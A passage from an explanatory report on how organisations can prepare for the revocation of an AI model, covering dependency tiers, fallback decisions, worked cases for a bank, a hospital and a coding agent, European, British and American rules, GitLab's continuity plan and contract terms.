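| 2 | High | Another model, rules or people | Rehearse the fallback and set limits for running on it |
| 3 | Low | Nothing | Make sure important services do not come to depend on the component |
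| 4 | Low | Another model | Ordinary monitoring |

Shelby gives no tier for a component of low importance that rules or people could replace. Tier 4 seems the natural place for it.

A component can change tier even if nobody modifies the AI. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm's customer-service assistant is in Tier 2 because a staffed contact centre could handle its queries. If the firm shrinks the contact centre to save money, the assistant moves towards Tier 1, but the firm's records still show Tier 2.

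This reasoning underlies Shelby's central claim that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Human takeover counts as a control only if the firm employs the people, they can still do the job without AI, and they practise often enough. Taken literally, the claim is slightly too strong, since a written plan that lists the affected systems and names who decides can save hours even if the rest of it is unstaffed. But the claim is right for assigning tiers, because a firm that relies on an unstaffed plan will put a Tier 1 service in Tier 2 and prepare too little.

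Shelby also recommends rating each supplier as a whole. Five minor uses of one company's model may each belong in Tier 4, but a firm that lost all five at once could be in serious trouble.

Shelby acknowledges several limits. The ratings are judgements, and nobody has calibrated the boundaries between tiers. A single firm cannot see how many others depend on the same model. It is also hard to detect a decline in a model that runs on a supplier's computers and may change without notice. Shelby developed the method for the UK and the EU. The examples are invented, so there is no evidence yet that firms using the method cope better when they lose a model.

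### What the tiers leave out

The tiers show how much preparation a service needs, but give less help in choosing the fallback. Four further questions matter for revocation.

Whether a model is substitutable depends partly on why it was revoked. A firm might rate a Claude model as substitutable because an older Claude model does the job nearly as well. That rating would have held under the June order but not under the February ban. A firm can therefore rate each component three times: for the loss of the model, for the loss of its supplier, and for a defect that other models may share.

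The firm also has to consider how long the loss may last. British rules require financial firms to set an impact tolerance, the most disruption to a service that they can accept, but this doesn't establish how long a fallback can keep running. Manual processing that works on the first day may fail in the second week, so each fallback needs its own time limit. An airline's minimum equipment list similarly limits how long a plane can fly with a given item out of service.

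Staff may not have time to choose a fallback after the model is revoked, depending on how quickly its loss causes harm. The fallback must already be running if damage would occur within seconds. If nothing would go wrong for a week, staff can compare substitutes after the revocation.

Finally, a weaker answer may be worse than none. Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, a mistake that nobody catches costs $H$, and having no answer costs $W$. If the substitute makes such mistakes in a share $e$ of its answers, it is better than a pause only when

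$$eH < W, \quad \text{or} \quad e < \frac{W}{H}$$

If a bad change to a live database does 50 times as much harm as a day's delay, the substitute's rate of uncaught mistakes has to be below 2%. By the $3/n$ rule, the substitute would have to complete 150 tasks without a mistake to establish that with reasonable confidence. If an uncaught mistake in an internal summary does only twice as much harm as a delay, a rate of 40% would be tolerable.

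The cost of waiting grows as the pause goes on. If each day's delay costs the same, the limit for the database would rise from 2% to 20% after ten days. Even then, an unreliable model is not necessarily a good choice, because paying a person to do the work may be cheaper. A decision to pause therefore needs a date on which someone reconsiders it.

### Switching automatically or pausing

When a model is revoked late on a Friday, software has to handle the next request before any manager sees it. Two research firms that advised companies in June emphasised different ways of doing this.

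Forrester's *Total Recall* argued for portability, recommending that companies have software that can reroute work across suppliers, fallback models tested in advance, and a list of every workflow that names a particular model. It advised against simply replacing an American supplier with a foreign one, since that exchanges one government's control for another's, but suggested exploring foreign suppliers as backups. The two recommendations are compatible because a company with a foreign backup gains an option instead of just depending on a different supplier.

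Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) was more cautious about switching to a fallback. It advised companies to "control fallback routing by workload risk, not vendor defaults", and to pause work that could not tolerate lower quality, different safety behaviour or different tool use. To decide what to deal with first, they should rank the affected processes by importance, how independently the AI acts, whether its actions can be undone, and how much the process depends on the suspended model.

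Automatic switching kept Cosmic customers' agents running in June. If a person had needed to approve each switch, many harmless jobs would have waited all weekend. Hua's study also suggests that everyday coding lost little from the change.

But an automatic switch can let a drop in quality go unnoticed, and it gives the fallback model the primary's permissions. An agent moved to Opus 4.8 that night might have kept its access to customer records and payments even though it had become easier to hijack.

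Forrester and Gartner disagree less than their headline advice implies. Forrester also warns that models behave differently and that rerouting takes engineering work, and Gartner accepts approved substitutes. The choice should depend on whether anyone has tested the substitute on the task in question. A sensible default is to switch automatically if the substitute has passed those tests and people can undo its mistakes, and otherwise to pause until a person decides.

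An operator can also switch models and reduce permissions at the same time. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) describe fallback as "a designed operating regime, not an improvised human response". Their scheme narrows what an AI system may do at the first warning signs, applies more conservative rules if the signs recur, and requires a person to authorise each commitment if the danger persists. The system logs its state, the trigger, the action and the reason at every step. The paper is conceptual and does not test the scheme. A revocation gives no gradual warning, so an operator would have to narrow the substitute's permissions from its first request.

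### Three worked cases

The plans below are for invented organisations, and the limits are starting points for an operator to adjust.

| | Bank's transaction monitoring | Hospital's image triage | Coding agent with production access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fallback chain** | Rules that already run beside the model; staff checks on large payments; holding those payments overnight | Urgency marked by the referring doctor; extra or remote radiologists; sending emergency patients elsewhere | An older model; another supplier's model; engineers alone; urgent repairs only |
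| **Reduced permissions** | Software may hold a payment, but only staff may dismiss an alert | No substitute AI may reorder scans until the hospital has tested an authorised one | The substitute drafts changes in a test copy, and engineers release them |
| **Time limit** | Five days, then a senior manager tightens the rules or accepts the risk in writing | Next step when urgent scans wait over 30 minutes; staffing review after 48 hours | Ten working days, then a review of how carefully engineers are checking |
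| **Condition for return** | Permission confirmed and saved cases passed; the model then re-screens payments made in its absence | Authorised version confirmed; it finds as many bleeds in past scans as before | Permission confirmed and saved cases passed; the agent regains its permissions one at a time |

Transaction monitoring looks for payments that may involve fraud or money laundering. One of Shelby's examples of a Tier 1 dependency is a bank that replaced its rules engine with a machine-learning model and then scrapped the rules. The plan in the table assumes a bank that still maintains its rules.

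Stolen money can leave the bank within seconds, so the bank runs the rules on every payment, even while the model is working. If it loses the model, it doesn't have to switch to the rules because they are already running. The rules, which are the simplest fallback, therefore come first in this chain. Staff can add a second model alongside them after testing it on recent payments with known outcomes.

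In this case, weaker monitoring is better than none. With no monitoring, the bank would have to either let every fraudulent payment through or block all payments, including customers' rent. But fixed rules become less effective as criminals learn them. If the bank checks every payment above £5,000, thieves will soon send £4,900, so the rules should not run alone for long. Re-screening payments after the model returns cannot recover stolen money, but it can reveal patterns of laundering. If the bank withdrew the model because it had missed a kind of fraud, a different model would have to do the re-screening.

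The hospital's AI checks brain scans for signs of bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every scan, so the service can continue without the AI, but patients with a bleed may be harmed within hours if their scans wait in the queue.

Suppose 40 scans are waiting and one radiologist needs five minutes for each. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, a new scan waits 200 minutes, while a scan that the AI moves to the front waits at most five. If a weaker model misses a patient's bleed and keeps moving other scans ahead of that patient's, the patient will wait more than 200 minutes, which is worse than having no AI. The weaker model might still help patients on average, but the hospital cannot show that overnight.

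Doctors' urgency ratings are a safer start, provided the order form has a field for them. The hospital should track how long scans wait as well as the days elapsed, because a busy night can overwhelm the radiologists long before the 48 hours are up. If the AI was withdrawn for missing bleeds, the hospital should also check scans still waiting near the back of the queue.

The coding agent can change a company's live systems. Losing it does little immediate harm because most new features can wait, but a weaker model with the same access could delete a database in seconds. The plan therefore lets a substitute start drafting code at once but not release anything. The company should cancel the agent's passwords for live systems, since an instruction not to use them may fail.

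Some of the agent's work may be more urgent, such as restarting crashed servers at night. The company needs ordinary scripts and an engineer on call for that work. The ten-day limit exists because engineers who approve dozens of drafts a day may gradually stop reading them. A reviewer could insert a few faults into the test copy and count how many the engineers catch.

### What European rules require

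The EU's AI Act has the least demanding rules on fallbacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Technical redundancy may provide this resilience, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A backup is therefore one option among several, and the article does not require anyone to test it. According to *Recital 75*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a fail-safe plan can be a mechanism for safely interrupting the system, so a supplier could rely on a safe stop and offer no substitute.

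Article 15 does not apply yet. In 2026 the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Switching models in an emergency might count as a significant change, so a supplier should settle that question before it needs to switch.

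Of the three worked cases, only the hospital's system is likely to be high-risk, because the Act generally leaves fraud detection and ordinary coding tools out of that category. Even for the hospital, the Commission may limit how Article 15 applies where medical-device law already gives equal protection.

The EU's rules for finance are much stricter. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers computer services generally, including AI models that support a financial service. Article 28 requires an exit strategy for any outside service that supports a critical or important function. Firms must identify alternatives and plan how to move to them, and their exit plans "shall be sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically". Before signing a contract, they must also consider whether the supplier would be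 hard to replace and whether they already depend on it for other critical functions.

An exit plan is for leaving a supplier permanently, while a continuity plan covers the first hours and days after a failure. A revocation may need both, since nobody knows at first whether it will last. Article 11, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires firms to test their continuity plans at least yearly. A fallback can break unnoticed between tests, so yearly testing is a low minimum.

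The European Union's technical standards under DORA, dated March 2024, come closer to covering revocation than the other rules do. When firms test how they would cope without a supplier, they must consider scenarios linked to the supplier's failure or to "political risks" in its home country, where relevant. A European bank that uses an American model would find it hard to argue after June 2026 that such a scenario is irrelevant.

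The standards also require response and recovery plans to specify what activates and deactivates them. When a firm tests switching to backup systems, it must check that the backup can run critical functions for long enough and that the firm can restore normal service. An AI operator in any industry could adopt these requirements.

### What British and American rules require

In the UK, financial firms must show that they can keep important services within their impact tolerances during severe but plausible disruption. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, explains in a statement how this applies to outsourced services. It expects firms to "develop, maintain, and test" a continuity plan and an exit strategy for each material outsourcing arrangement. Plans for a sudden exit, such as after a supplier's insolvency, should be "tested as far as possible".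 Firms should also decide in advance who may activate a plan, and define success by measures such as cost, time and working functions.

The PRA lets a firm bring the work in-house, move it to another supplier or use any other workable fallback. This is sensible, since the best fallback for payments differs from the best one for letters. But the phrase "as far as possible" allows weak tests. A firm could simulate an insolvency every year without considering what it would do if a foreign government took action against its model.

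Britain also oversees some suppliers directly. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four, with oversight starting on 13 July 2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among them. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that a parliamentary committee called in January for the government to designate the major AI providers by the end of 2026. Designation would require a supplier to manage risks to its own service and inform customers during incidents. It would not let the supplier ignore a US government order, and the FCA stresses that financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

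American banks have no detailed rule on this, but in June 2023 the three main federal banking regulators issued guidance advising them to plan for the end of a supplier relationship, when they could move the work to another supplier, bring it in-house or stop it. The guidance does not have the force of law and does not require a bank to test a substitute model.

US medical device rules give the hospital an unusual advantage because its fallback is always in use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines radiology triage software as a tool that works alongside the usual reading of scans and does not remove any scans from the queue. Replacing the AI is harder, because a manufacturer generally needs new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the FDA to authorise specific planned changes in advance.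 It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept a complete change of model, but a manufacturer could find out before a revocation.

| Rule | What it asks for | Must the fallback be tested? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Resilience, for which a backup is one option | No |
| DORA and its standards | Continuity and exit plans for critical functions | Yes, with continuity plans tested at least yearly |
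| PRA statement | Continuity and exit plans for material outsourcing | Expected, and "as far as possible" for sudden exits |
| UK critical third parties | Resilience of the supplier's own service | It does not cover the customer's fallback |
| US bank guidance, 2023 | Planning for the end of a supplier relationship | No |
| FDA rules on triage software | Normal reading continues beside the AI | No separate test, but staff use it every day |

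### GitLab's AI Continuity Plan

Few companies publish their plans for losing a model. GitLab has published its *AI Continuity Plan*, though it wrote the plan for a different problem. The company has promised not to use AI suppliers that train their models on its customers' content, and the plan describes what happens if a supplier changes its terms.

GitLab's lawyers first decide whether the change would seriously harm customers. If so, the company considers switching off the affected features and posting a notice on its status page. Meanwhile, staff look for a substitute among the models already connected to GitLab's abstraction layer, the software between its product and the models. They test the substitute on a small scale for the affected feature. If it passes, engineers redirect requests to it immediately, usually without releasing a new version of GitLab.

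This part would work well for many revocations. It pauses a feature instead of sending its requests to an untested model, which is close to Gartner's advice. It also assigns the test to both the team that built the feature and a group that specialises in evaluating models.

The plan is much slower if no connected model is suitable. GitLab then has to choose a new supplier, negotiate a contract, connect the model and give customers 30 days' notice, during which they can object. Fable 5's suspension lasted 18 days, so a company in GitLab's position that began looking for a new supplier on the first day would have had its primary model back before the notice period ended. The notice protects customers' data and is worth keeping, but because of it, a supplier can serve as an emergency fallback only if the company has already approved and announced it.

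The plan also has a short process for security incidents at suppliers. It does not mention government orders, limit how long a system can run on a substitute, reduce permissions during that time, or set a condition for returning to the original model. It calls for every team to be trained and ready but does not schedule drills. GitLab may keep such measures in other documents, but another company that copied the plan would need to add them.

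### What a contract can promise

A contract works best when the supplier chooses to leave, as OpenAI did with Cursor. For critical functions in finance, DORA requires the contract to include a "mandatory adequate transition period", so that the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves.

A government order can make that promise impossible to keep. Anthropic could not lawfully have kept serving foreign customers in June, regardless of their contracts. Forrester adds that the law may forbid a supplier from warning its customers. Many contracts also contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. Depending on the wording, a customer might lose the model, have no claim for damages and still owe money under a minimum-spending commitment. Gartner advised companies to check these clauses, noting that most business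 agreements did not anticipate a government suspending a model.

A customer can still negotiate terms that a supplier could keep under most orders:

- The supplier passes on the order, or as much of it as the law allows, as soon as it can.
- Payments for the revoked model stop, and the customer can spend prepaid money on other models.
- The supplier reserves enough capacity on a named older model for all the customer's traffic.
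- The customer can export its prompts, logs and unfinished work after the model is switched off.
- Either side can end the contract if the suspension lasts longer than a set period, such as 30 days.

Reserved capacity is probably the most valuable of these, but the customer also needs a contract with a second supplier in case the order covers everything the first one makes.

The PRA suggests considering escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of software and releases it if the supplier fails. Few suppliers of leading AI models are likely to agree to this, because they would have to deposit their most valuable secret. The June order would probably have blocked a release to foreign customers anyway, because handing over the model would itself have been an export. An open-weight model on the customer's own machines is a more dependable protection.

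Companies also depend on models inside other firms' products. Forrester recommends asking each software vendor which models its product uses, how it will announce changes and whether it has tested a fallback. A vendor that switches models without notice could send a customer's data to a company the customer has never approved.

A company's promises can also limit which fallback it may use. Greenberg Traurig warned in June that before moving work to another model, companies should check their commitments to customers, restrictions on data, validation procedures and industry rules. For example, a law firm may have promised clients that their documents will stay in one country, while its only tested fallback runs in another. The firm can ask clients to accept that fallback when they sign, but if it waits until the primary model is revoked, it may not hear from all of them in time.
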